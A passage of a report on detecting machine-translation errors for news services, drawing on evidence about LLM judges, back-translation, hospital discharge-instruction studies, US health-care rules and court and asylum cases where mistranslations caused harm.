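The clearest comparison comes from medicine, where software drafts clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of using a language model to check such notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. When a note contained added or altered information, the model scored it below an otherwise identical correct note 79% to 94% of the time. When information was missing, the model scored the note lower only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and combining several answers did not solve the problem.

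People also have difficulty spotting omissions. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared two rounds of human annotation and found an F1 of only 0.36 for omissions. Four language models scored between 0.06 and 0.30 against the human annotations. Some of the software's apparent mistakes may therefore be omissions that the annotators missed.

Common tests can also miss omissions. Guttmann and colleagues point out that the 2025 method for scoring marked errors ignores them entirely because it counts characters in the translation.

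### Back-translation

Back-translation lets someone who can't read the target language look for errors. A second system translates the text back into the source language, and an editor or a program compares the result with the original. If "El tribunal no ha autorizado la extradición" ("The court has not authorized the extradition") comes back without *no*, the editor can see that something has gone wrong. Missing denials and invented countries should show up in the same way.

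But some errors disappear when the text is translated back. Suppose an English story is about the country of Georgia and the Polish translation uses the word for the American state. Both Polish words translate into English as "Georgia", so the two English texts match. If one system mistranslates *halb acht* as "half eight", another could easily turn this back into *halb acht*. Literal mistranslations are especially likely to survive the check because they keep much of the original wording.

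The return translation can also introduce errors. If it does so in 1% of the 1,000 segments, it will cause about 10 false alarms a day, as many as there are real errors. Natural translations cause more false alarms because they often come back in different words. Using a different system for the return reduces the chance that both translations contain the same error. For a service that translates out of English, the return is also likely to be the better translation, since systems are usually more accurate when translating into English.

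The software has to produce roughly one extra translation per story. The editor's time is a larger burden if a person has to read both versions. A natural language inference program could compare them first, checking in both directions that each sentence follows from its counterpart.

### Comparing two systems

A newsroom can also have two systems translate the same story and look for differences in meaning. If the court authorises an extradition in one translation and refuses it in the other, at least one translation is wrong. The newsroom doesn't need a human reference translation or a scorer trained on the target language for this check.

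Suppose each system makes a critical error in 1% of segments. If their errors were independent, both would err in the same segment only once in 10,000. In practice, the systems were probably trained on similar text, and an ambiguous sentence or a bad transcript can cause errors in both. If the second system repeats 3 of the first system's 10 daily errors, the comparison will miss those 3. The second system's other 7 errors will raise alarms about correct translations.

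The software has to compare meanings, and it will sometimes make mistakes. Comparing the wording instead would produce many more false alarms, since "declined to comment" and "would not comment" mean the same thing.

The second system also has to be good enough. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, Microsoft's translations into Lingala scored far higher than those of the other six systems, so comparing Microsoft's output with one of the others would mainly reveal the other system's mistakes. Running one model several times is not enough either. On the 2021 collection of critical errors, GPT-4o's MCC was 0.41 with improved instructions and 0.42 when Chopra and colleagues took the majority of three answers.

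### Asking the same questions of both texts

AskQE, a method from 2025, checks a translation by having a language model write questions that the source text answers. The model then answers them twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation of the target text, and software compares the answers. For the extradition story, one question might be "Did the court authorise the extradition?" If the translation has lost the negation, the answer is "no" from the source and "yes" from the back-translation. A mismatch is more useful to an editor than a low score because it identifies the fact to check.

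Questions can also reveal omissions. "What does the mayor say about the allegations?" has no answer in a translation that leaves out the denial. Fox and colleagues found that a similar method worked for clinical notes. Their software listed the facts in the conversation, then checked whether each one was in the note, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. This method and the best single-step check gave opposite results on ten notes, and a physician on the research team agreed with this method every time. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and the software did not have to compare two languages.

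Questions based only on the source are more likely to miss additions. If the source doesn't say whose nuclear programme it is discussing, the model is unlikely to generate a question about that, and an invented reference to North Korea may pass. A second set of questions, based on the translation, would help. The method also has the weaknesses of back-translation. "Where did this happen?" gets the answer "Georgia" from both texts, whether the Polish story refers to the country or the US state. The check takes more computing than many others because the software has to write questions, answer them twice and compare the answers, and it can make a mistake at each step.

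### Choosing a threshold

With a check that produces a score, the broadcaster decides how low the score must be before an editor looks at the segment. Flagging more segments gives editors more work, and flagging fewer leaves more errors for readers. These illustrative figures show the effect for the service with 1,000 segments and 10 critical errors a day:

| Threshold | Real alarms | False alarms | Editor's time at two minutes each | Errors left for readers |
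|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 9 | 297 | 10.2 hours | 1 |
| Middle | 8 | 99 | 3.6 hours | 2 |
| Lenient | 5 | 20 | 0.8 hours | 5 |

The cautious threshold takes over six more hours of work a day than the middle one to catch one more error. The lenient threshold saves almost three hours compared with the middle one but misses three more errors. The figures in the last column also depend on the editor recognising every real error among the alarms.

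Combining checks involves the same compromise. Suppose the service runs two independent checks, each as good as the one in the first example. If the editor reviews every segment that either check flags, the checks catch 9.6 errors a day on average and raise 188 false alarms. If the editor reviews only segments that both flag, they catch 6.4 errors and raise about 10 false alarms. Real checks are unlikely to be independent, because many share a weakness in detecting omissions.

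The threshold with the best test result is not always the safest choice. Garland and Berger preferred a check whose accuracy changed little when they moved the threshold slightly, even if another check had a higher peak accuracy. This makes sense for news too, because a change of subject or translation model can shift all the scores.

### Letting software clear low-risk text

The case for letting software approve some text without an editor is that bilingual editors have limited time and also miss errors. In the first example, the 893 segments without an alarm contain two critical errors, a rate of 0.22% compared with 1% before the check. If software approves those segments, the editor can concentrate on the rest, which are more likely to be wrong. The argument is stronger for subjects that rarely produce critical errors, such as routine sports fixtures. If one segment in 1,000 has a critical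 error before the check, catching 80% of these errors leaves about one in 5,000.

But broadcasters publish whole stories, not separate segments. If the 107 alarms fall at random across the 40 stories, only about two stories a day will have none. With the lenient threshold, about 21 stories will have no alarm, but two or three of them will contain a critical error. In practice, alarms probably cluster in difficult stories, which would leave more stories clear. Even so, a check that seems useful for segments may save little work on whole stories, or let through too many stories with critical errors.

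The 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT26) introduced a task that resembles deciding whether to publish a translation without human review. Software must identify segments that could be "published or consumed without further human intervention". A segment counts as free of errors if it has a human score of at least 85 out of 100 and no marked errors, including errors of style. The organisers rank entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the software's decisions match the human judgements. They also compare entries with a program that approves nothing, which lets no errors through but leaves editors to check every segment.

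This standard is stricter than a newsroom needs in one way, because an awkward phrase disqualifies a segment just as a false verdict does. Annotators in the 2026 evaluation marked more than five errors per translation on average, so software that applied the standard correctly would probably approve few of those texts. Ordinary news should be easier. But the MCC doesn't show how many of the wrongly approved segments contained critical errors, which a broadcaster would want to know.

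People are also unreliable at judging whether a translation is free of errors. When Tencent had ten annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, the standard deviation of the scores for a single translation averaged about 16 points, so one annotator could easily give a translation 75 and another 95. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, the F1 between two rounds of human annotation was only 0.10 for the label "no error". The four language models scored between 0 and 0.15 on that label.

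Automatic checks can vary even more in a language with little data. *Enemray* (2026) tested five models on 274 machine translations from English into Hassaniya, the Arabic dialect of Mauritania. One model reported no errors in 227 of the translations, and another reported none in only 19. The best overall score for finding and classifying the errors was 17 out of 100. A Hassaniya news service without human review could therefore publish most of its translations or almost none, depending on which model its developers chose.

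On this evidence, software can reasonably block obvious failures and decide what an editor should check first, but it should not approve reports of crimes, court cases or casualties by itself. For routine subjects, a broadcaster could test automatic approval by having bilingual reviewers check a sample of the approved stories. As in a launch test, they should count how many stories contain a critical error, because even one critical error per 1,000 segments could affect one in every 40 stories of 25 segments.

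## How hospitals found translation errors

An automatic check is useful only if it helps someone make a better decision. The most direct test of this comes from medicine. Researchers gave doctors either a quality label or a back-translation and asked whether they would hand the translation to a patient. Medical researchers have also estimated how often translation errors could hurt someone. Broadcasters have not published a similar estimate for news.

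Most of this work concerns discharge instructions, the written advice patients take home from hospital about their diagnosis, medicines and follow-up appointments. Nearly all of the work comes from the United States, where 28.5 million people have limited English, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026).

### Early tests of Google Translate

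Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate on emergency department instructions in 2019. Professional translators judged 8% of the Spanish translations and 19% of the Chinese ones inaccurate, and rated 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese as potentially harmful. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) cites these figures and extends the test to more languages. If all the potentially harmful translations were also inaccurate, about a quarter of the inaccurate Spanish translations and two-fifths of the inaccurate Chinese ones could have hurt a patient.

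Taira and colleagues took 20 sentences that their own emergency department often used and ran them through Google Translate into seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care, read the translations and explained in English what they meant. A doctor or nurse practitioner then judged how serious any misunderstanding would be. The translation kept the intended meaning this often:

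| Language | Volunteers | Meaning kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spanish | 5 | 94% |
| Tagalog | 4 | 90% |
| Korean | 2 | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 3 | 82% |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 77.5% |
| Farsi | 2 | 67.5% |
| Armenian | 2 | 55% |

Because there were only two Armenian volunteers, the true figure for Armenian could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%, but even 71% is far below the Spanish result. The volunteers had lived in the United States for 23 years on average, so they may have been able to guess the English behind a bad translation when a recent immigrant could not.

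Some errors were absurd. In Armenian, advice to take ibuprofen for pain was translated as advice to take an "anti-tank missile." A Chinese error was more dangerous. An instruction to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, until a doctor had reviewed the patient's test results became an instruction to stop taking soybean, so a patient could follow it and keep taking the drug.

### Which gaps have closed

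By 2024, researchers were also testing ChatGPT. Brewster and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on standardised instructions for children. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* that both tools did about as well as the professionals in Portuguese.

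The instructions hospitals give out are often less tidy than standardised ones. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) compared translations of 34 discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued in English. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural system built only for translation, each translated them into four languages. The hospital had also considered a language model, but its informatics staff worried about hallucinations.

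Other professional translators scored the translations in 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. They saw each translation beside the English text and were not told whether a person or a machine had produced the translation, though they may sometimes have been able to tell from the style. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient. Paediatricians decided the cases the translators were unsure about.

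| Language | Sections with such an error: machine | Sections: human | Whole instructions with such an error: machine | Whole instructions: human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the machine and human translations each had clinically impactful errors in ten sections, but the machine's errors were spread across eight instructions and the human translators' across four. With so few instructions, this difference may be due to chance.

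More than half of the Chinese instructions contained an error that could affect care, even though professionals had translated them. Strict scoring may explain part of this result. A broadcaster could check how strict its own reviewers are by including a few unlabelled human translations in a launch test.

In the scorers' examples of errors, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", and a feeding tube became a test tube. In another example, the translation of a plan for a child who felt unwell left out the sentence about taking rescue medicine.

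The hospital tried to improve the system by giving it documents that professionals had already translated: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. In a small blind comparison, only the Vietnamese output improved. Microsoft did not offer this option for Somali, the language whose translations most needed improvement.

Wu, Mackey and colleagues tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate by having them translate four short instructions, adapted from real ones, into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. One hospital translator per language compared the output with the English without knowing which tool had produced it. Google Translate and Copilot each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian instructions and one of the four Portuguese ones, mainly in abbreviations and explanations of the diagnosis. The translators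 found no potentially harmful text in Vietnamese, or from ChatGPT-4 in any language. Each of these two results rests on only 12 translations, so the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as 22%.

Two smaller studies also favour language models. In the pilot study *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, interpreters reviewed translations by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and the researchers concluded that they were clinically acceptable. The one translation flagged for further review involved regional differences in vocabulary. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, which covers speech in 20 outpatient consultations, ChatGPT was the most accurate of the three tools.

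Machine translation of discharge instructions now seems close to professional quality in Spanish and Portuguese. In Seattle, translations into Chinese and Somali were still well behind. The evidence on Vietnamese is mixed. Microsoft's system did badly in Seattle, while the three tools tested in 2024 did no apparent harm. But Wu, Mackey and colleagues also cite a study of surgical instructions in which ChatGPT's Vietnamese error rate was unacceptably high. Neither they nor Martos and colleagues tested Armenian or Farsi, the languages with the weakest translations in 2021. Newer models would probably do better in all these languages, but a hospital would have to test them to know by how much.

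Taira, Martos, Wu and their colleagues had the text translated for their studies, so reviewers found the errors before any patient could have read them. Experts therefore estimated the harm, and nobody observed which errors patients noticed or acted on.

### What helped doctors who could not read the translation

The reviewers in those studies could read the target language, but a doctor in a busy emergency department often can't. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested what helps doctors who can't. The researchers showed 65 physicians who spoke English and no Chinese 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. They deliberately picked complex sentences and words with several meanings.

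Three bilingual physicians had already compared the translations with the English. They judged 13 of the 28 inadequate and rated nine as posing a moderate or greater clinical risk, including one that was life-threatening.

Each participant first went through the sentences without help. For each one, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient. They then repeated the task with one of two aids:

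- Thirty physicians saw a quality estimation label. A program called COMET-QE scored each translation, and the researchers converted the score into one of three descriptions: the meaning was consistent with the source, mostly retained or only partly preserved.
- Thirty-five saw a back-translation, for which Google Translate turned the Chinese back into English.

A decision was right if the physician gave out an adequate translation or held back an inadequate one. The main score also took account of confidence. If c is the confidence rating, then:

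score = average of (+c/5 for each right decision, −c/5 for each wrong one) × 100

A physician who was always fully confident and right 60% of the time would score 20. The quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6. Both groups saw the same sentences twice, so practice could have helped, but the back-translation group's small gain suggests that practice made little difference.

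On dangerous errors, however, back-translation worked much better. Mehandru and colleagues give the share of physicians who decided correctly on seven sentences:

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
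| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkiller, with no drinking or driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The average across the six riskier sentences was 87% with back-translation and 46% with the labels. This was partly because the labels were unreliable. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, COMET-QE put two in the best category and only two in the worst. A physician who saw "retains most of the meaning" could not know that the missing part was the dose. Back-translation showed physicians the words, so they could recognise a medically wrong instruction.

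Physicians who used back-translation did worse on adequate translations, so it did not raise the overall score. They presumably held some back, or approved them with little confidence, because the back-translated English looked odd. This would matter more in ordinary use, where far fewer translations are wrong than in this experiment, in which nearly half were. A larger share of the translations that physicians doubted would then be adequate.

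The physicians also had more confidence in quality estimation, even though it let through more of the dangerous errors. Those who had used it rated their trust in it for their work at 2.6 out of 5. Those who had used back-translation rated their trust in Google Translate at 1.6, probably because they had seen its mistakes.

Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining quality estimation with back-translation, though they did not test this. One way would be to use quality estimation for routine text and add a back-translation wherever an error could be serious. The experiment covered one language pair and used a scoring program from 2021, and newer software that marks the suspect words might close some of the gap. The physicians asked for similar help. They most wanted a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medically relevant error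 categories.

### The US rule on human review

US health regulations do not leave this decision to a doctor with a back-translation. The relevant rule implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. It applies to organisations that receive federal funds, such as most hospitals, as well as to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the insurance exchanges created under the act. The text is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

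- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

eCFR's *Definitions* does not define "critical", so hospitals have to interpret the term themselves. This hardly matters for discharge instructions, because a dose has to be accurate and a diagnosis is usually technical. *Definitions* does define a qualified translator as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in both languages, can translate accurately and impartially "without changes, omissions, or additions", and follows professional ethics.

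The rule ensures that the reviewer can read both texts, though it doesn't specify how to review the translation. The BBC requires journalists to approve everything it publishes, but doesn't require them to be able to read both texts. HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter of guidance, adds that employees do not qualify just by describing themselves as proficient. In an emergency, staff may use a machine translation immediately if a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable. Where the rule does not require review, the letter advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors.

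Slator reported that an earlier version of the rule also allowed machine translation only with a qualified translator's review. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* reports that when HHS proposed the current version, it argued that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use. Recent results weaken that argument for Spanish, but the Somali results still support it.

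The rule took effect in July 2024 and was still in force in 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination, which include language access. The executive order that made English the country's official language also did not release health care providers from their other language obligations, according to KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*.

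Patients may still find it harder to bring a complaint under a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. In July 2026, HHS (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. That liability had covered policies that put a group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. LeadingAge, which represents providers of services for older people, concluded that people with such claims now have effectively no recourse under Title VI. The change did not amend the translation rule itself.

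### When the alternative is no translation

Critics can reasonably object that compulsory review leaves many patients with nothing to read. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals may get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases, but usually wait several days. By then an emergency patient has gone home. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a recent study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language.

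Some doctors were already using machine translation to avoid the wait. Of the physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment, 17% used Google Translate for discharge instructions about once a month, and another 14% used it more often. The physicians were volunteers, so these figures may not be typical, and they predate the current rule. But they suggest that requiring review without enough translators may lead staff to use unreviewed translations unofficially.

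This evidence shows that translations are scarce, but not that patients would be better off with unreviewed ones. Testing that would require comparing what patients do with and without them, such as how many take the right dose. The accuracy studies suggest that the benefit depends on the language. In Spanish, the Seattle system's translations had as many sections with clinically impactful errors as the professionals' did, so waiting several days for a professional translation may not be worthwhile. In Somali, 33 of the 34 machine-translated instructions had at least one such error, and a hospital could hardly justify handing them out.

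Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English text, having an interpreter explain it by phone and asking the patient to repeat the advice in their own words. Most US hospitals have phone interpreters, so this can happen before the patient leaves. But the patient then has nothing they can read at home. Khoong and colleagues suggest adding a machine translation to the English text, with a warning about possible errors. A relative or pharmacist who reads English could then check anything that looks strange.

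### What carries over to news

Newsrooms could choose which translations to review the way the US rule does, by what the text is for and how technical it is, not by the software's confidence score. For example, an editor could decide in advance that every report of a criminal charge needs a bilingual check. The hospital studies' severity scale uses categories such as "delays care", which means little in a story about a bribery trial, so newsrooms would need new ones, such as whether a reader might miss an evacuation order.

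The success of back-translation is harder to repeat in news. The physicians could spot dangerous errors partly because they knew what sensible medical advice looks like. In a news exchange, the person with equivalent knowledge is usually the reporter who wrote the story. An editor at the receiving newsroom may not know, for example, whether a court allowed or refused an extradition, so the back-translation should go to the reporter.

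Hospitals can also reuse translations. In Seattle, 27 of the 34 instructions consisted entirely of templates. A professional can translate a template once, and the hospital can give it to thousands of patients. Broadcasters could do the same for weather warnings, election results and sports fixtures, but few other stories are repetitive enough.

A hospital knows who its patients are, so it can ask them to explain the advice back before they leave and phone them if it later finds an error. Discharge instructions also normally include a number patients can call with questions. A broadcaster doesn't know who has read a story, and a reader who finds nothing odd in it has no reason to call. An error may also harm someone who never reads the story. For example, a man whom a Polish translation wrongly describes as convicted may not know any Polish.

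## How courts and asylum lawyers found translation errors

In a court case, it is usually clear whom a mistranslation could harm, and that defendant or asylum seeker may have a lawyer with good reason to prove the translation wrong. Many of the best-documented errors come from the United States, where police officers, court clerks and asylum applicants have relied on translation software.

### A traffic stop in Kansas

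Ryan Wolting, a Kansas state trooper, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora on 21 September 2017 in a car with a suspended registration. Wolting spoke no Spanish and Cruz-Zamora very little English, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish. Wolting later testified that he had asked to search the car and that Cruz-Zamora had answered "yeah, yeah, go". Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

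The prosecution relied on that answer, so it had to prove that Cruz-Zamora had knowingly agreed to the search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas explained in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018) that Google translated "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" But *buscar* means to look for something, and Google translated the Spanish back as "Can I find the car?" Wolting could have discovered the problem at the roadside by doing the same back-translation.

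Wolting's in-car camera had recorded the conversation, and two professional interpreters testified about it. Johana Garcia, who had translated the recording, said that a Spanish speaker would not ask the question that way. Sara Gardner counted nine occasions on which Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. She also corrected Garcia's transcript where Cruz-Zamora asks "How?", pointing out that *cómo* can also mean "What do you mean?"

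But nobody had saved what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen. The recording has only the sound of typing, followed by Cruz-Zamora's "Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." The judge, Carlos Murguia, could not tell what Cruz-Zamora was agreeing to. Because the prosecution had the burden of proof, the missing record counted against it, and Murguia excluded the drugs from evidence.

The prosecution made a fair point in response, that someone who speaks no Spanish can never judge a translation's accuracy, whether it comes from Google or a live interpreter. Murguia answered that an officer could reasonably use the app to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search, especially when more reliable options were available. His answer, like the US health-care rule on human review, depends on what the translation is for.

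### Judges who accepted the translation

Other courts have been more lenient. The Kansas ruling discusses a 2017 Texas case in which the court admitted the evidence even though the officer had also used "Puedo buscar". But that officer had first asked in English and pointed at the trunk, and the driver had opened it, which suggests that the driver understood.

A federal judge in Pennsylvania wrote in 2021 that Google Translate had "an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error", according to Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication*. In the ruling, quoted in Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*, the judge found that the app had turned an officer's request to search a car into a statement, which is harder to refuse. The judge still let the prosecution use the fentanyl the officer had found.

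In July 2025, a federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*. Judge Griffin (2025) upheld a Kentucky search in which a trooper had again typed the request into Google Translate and the driver had nodded. The trooper testified that the driver had answered earlier questions appropriately in English and had never seemed confused. The appeals court could overturn the lower court's view of the facts only if it was clearly wrong. The defence produced screenshots in which Google translated "search" as the Spanish word for "register", but Griffin considered the screenshots hypothetical because there was no evidence of a mistranslation in the actual conversation.

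The screenshots may not have shown an error. Spanish speakers commonly use *registrar* for searching a car, although it also means "to register". If that was the word in the screenshots, back-translation would have exposed a real mistake in Kansas but raised a false alarm in Kentucky. An interpreter could have explained the difference, but Griffin mentions no interpreter's testimony and no saved copy of the Spanish questions, so the lack of evidence of a mistranslation is only weak evidence that the translation was right.

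### An arrest over a greeting

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself smiling beside a bulldozer in a West Bank settlement, with a colloquial Arabic phrase meaning "good morning to you all". Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement after Facebook's software translated the phrase into Hebrew as "attack them", according to The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'*.

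The Arabic for "good morning" in the post differs by one letter from a phrase meaning "hurt them", as Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the bulldozer in the photo made the false translation more believable. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police realised their mistake while interrogating the man and released him, and Facebook later acknowledged the translation error.

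The police had the original post, and any officer who read Arabic could have checked it in seconds. An editor can make the same mistake with a story about a place where violence is common, because a mistranslation that adds an attack will fit what the editor expects.

### Asylum claims

Asylum seekers often have to tell their story several times, and officials look for contradictions between the versions. One Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan told US interviewers that she had been alone during an event. Her written statement seemed to place other people there with her, and a judge rejected her claim because of the difference. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents in 2020 and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), which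 describes the case, does not quote the Pashto, name the tool or report whether the woman later won asylum.

Here the court noticed the discrepancy and blamed the woman for it. The judge had reason to compare the two accounts, but nobody had yet checked the English against the Pashto.

In another case, a woman fleeing an abusive father called him "mi jefe", which Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* explains is a common colloquial term for one's father. Futurism's *Language Barrier*, citing the Guardian's report, says the app translated it literally as "my boss" and the authorities denied her claim. Back-translation would probably have missed this error, because "my boss" translates back to "mi jefe". A reviewer would have needed to know the colloquial meaning or notice that the rest of her account described a parent.

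A Brazilian man known as Carlos could not check his application because he could not read. In a California detention centre, he spoke Portuguese into a tablet and used an app to translate his answers. His translator, Samara Zuza, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the form sent to the court had the wrong city and state and contained reversed sentences. Zuza believes these errors led to the rejection of early attempts to secure his release. Carlos began working with her while he was still detained, and he left detention in May 2020 after six months.

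Respond is also the source of a much-repeated figure of 40%. In Context, one translator estimated that 40% of his Afghan cases had run into problems because of machine translation. In Rest of World, a member of Respond's Afghan team predicted that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if people relied on machines. Neither figure is a measured error rate, and people whose cases have gone wrong are more likely to seek the group's help.

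US immigration rules have long required anyone who translates a document to certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate it. This makes someone responsible for the translation, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone else checks it. An applicant who speaks into an app and copies the English onto a form may have no translator to certify it.

A later certified translation can also expose an earlier error. In a recent British appeal, a judge had disbelieved a man partly because the transcript of his asylum interview contradicted his written statement. His lawyers obtained a certified translation of the interview to show that the judge had made a factual mistake. According to the Upper Tribunal, the government did not oppose its use. This works whether a person or a machine made the first translation, as long as someone kept a record of the original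 words.

### What California's court records revealed

From about 2020 to April 2026, at least 32 California courts used an app to transcribe and translate conversations at counters and self-help centres. Legal aid groups began requesting the records in December 2023. CRLA's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from these advocates to the state's court administrators, sets some of the exchanges beside translations by qualified people:

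| Original, as the app recorded it | The app's translation | What the speaker meant |
|---|---|---|
| "yo tengo un DIU hay" | "I have an IUD" | I have a DUI |
| "means no contest" | "no hay competencia" ("there is no competition") | The plea would not dispute the charge |
| "tendré miedo Si me hace algo" | "I'll be scared If you do something to me" | I'm afraid this person might do something to me |
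| A sentence in Punjabi | "I have so much money" | I do not have so much money |

A DUI is the offence of driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and an IUD is a contraceptive device. The first error probably began in speech recognition. When a Spanish speaker says the English letters D-U-I, they sound very much like "DIU hay", and *DIU* is the correct Spanish abbreviation for an IUD. A bilingual reviewer who compared the English with the transcript could therefore have approved the translation. To find the error, the reviewer would have needed the recording or enough context to see that a contraceptive made no sense.

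The clerk in that exchange asked what paperwork the person wanted and eventually replied that the court had no case for them. In another conversation, a clerk seems to have told someone facing a $700 fine about a form for asking a judge to reduce it. The app transcribed this as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and accurately translated the mistaken text into Spanish. A third clerk, who received output such as "Not alive handanovic", told the person "you don't make sense" and ended the conversation.

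These clerks could see that something was wrong, but not what it was. The Punjabi error was more dangerous because the English made sense, so a clerk who read it had no reason to think the person might need help with a fee.

Unlike in the Kansas case, the app had kept a record of both sides of the conversation, so years later the advocates could still study exchanges from 2021. In their letter, they argue for stricter rules and use the most striking examples. They don't count the conversations that went well, so the letter shows what kinds of errors occurred but not how often.

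### Why these errors came to light

At least some of the records survived in each of these cases, but someone also needed a reason to examine them. Cruz-Zamora faced a drug prosecution, and the California advocates wanted to change the courts' policy. Qualified interpreters or translators could then explain what the original meant. In Kansas, the examination was worth paying for because the judge could exclude the evidence.

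The same incentives distort the evidence, because a defendant has good reason to claim not to have understood a question, whether or not that is true. Cruz-Zamora's case also reached a judge only because the trooper found drugs. If the search had found nothing, nobody would have asked whether Cruz-Zamora had agreed to it. The published rulings therefore leave out almost everyone who misunderstood such a question and was carrying nothing illegal.

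Contested cases are probably a tiny share of official uses of machine translation. Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, cites a survey of 2,520 British public service staff, at least 33% of whom had used machine translation at work. It had never come up in workplace training for 72% of respondents. Without training or records, most of these staff would be unlikely to discover an error.

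### Why courts use it anyway

Courts use machine translation mainly because interpreters and translators are scarce, especially for less common languages and in rural areas. Florencia Russ, a certified translator quoted in Runyon's *AI in court translation*, says that courts may have to postpone hearings when they can't find one, which leaves people waiting longer. Immigration agencies also value speed. Wang cites a US staff manual that called online tools "the most efficient approach" to translating refugees' posts. Wang also cites British asylum forms that applicants had to complete in English, with online translation recommended for help.

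The critics' own evidence shows how bad the alternatives can be. CRLA describes a judge who held a housing hearing before the Spanish interpreter arrived, and a court that asked a lawyer to interpret for a Cantonese-speaking client although the two shared no language. In such courts, as in hospitals, banning an app may leave people with no translation. But a clerk can also phone an interpreter, and the advocates found that many courts didn't use the phone services they already had.

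Orange County Superior Court in California has tried a more careful approach for written documents. It adapted Microsoft's Azure translator to court vocabulary, began with low-risk material such as educational texts and video scripts, and had certified translators score the output. Runyon reports these results:

| Language | Usable without changes | Minor corrections | Major errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
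| Spanish | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 57% | 39% | 4% |

Vietnamese needed far more correction than Spanish but had almost the same rate of major errors. A court that looked only at the first column would overestimate the difference in risk. Nobody can tell how precise the 3% and 4% are without knowing the number and length of the documents. The rates may also rise when the court starts translating juvenile reports of more than 100 pages. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*, the system has saved money and shortened turnaround times, even with human quality control.

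### The guidance that followed

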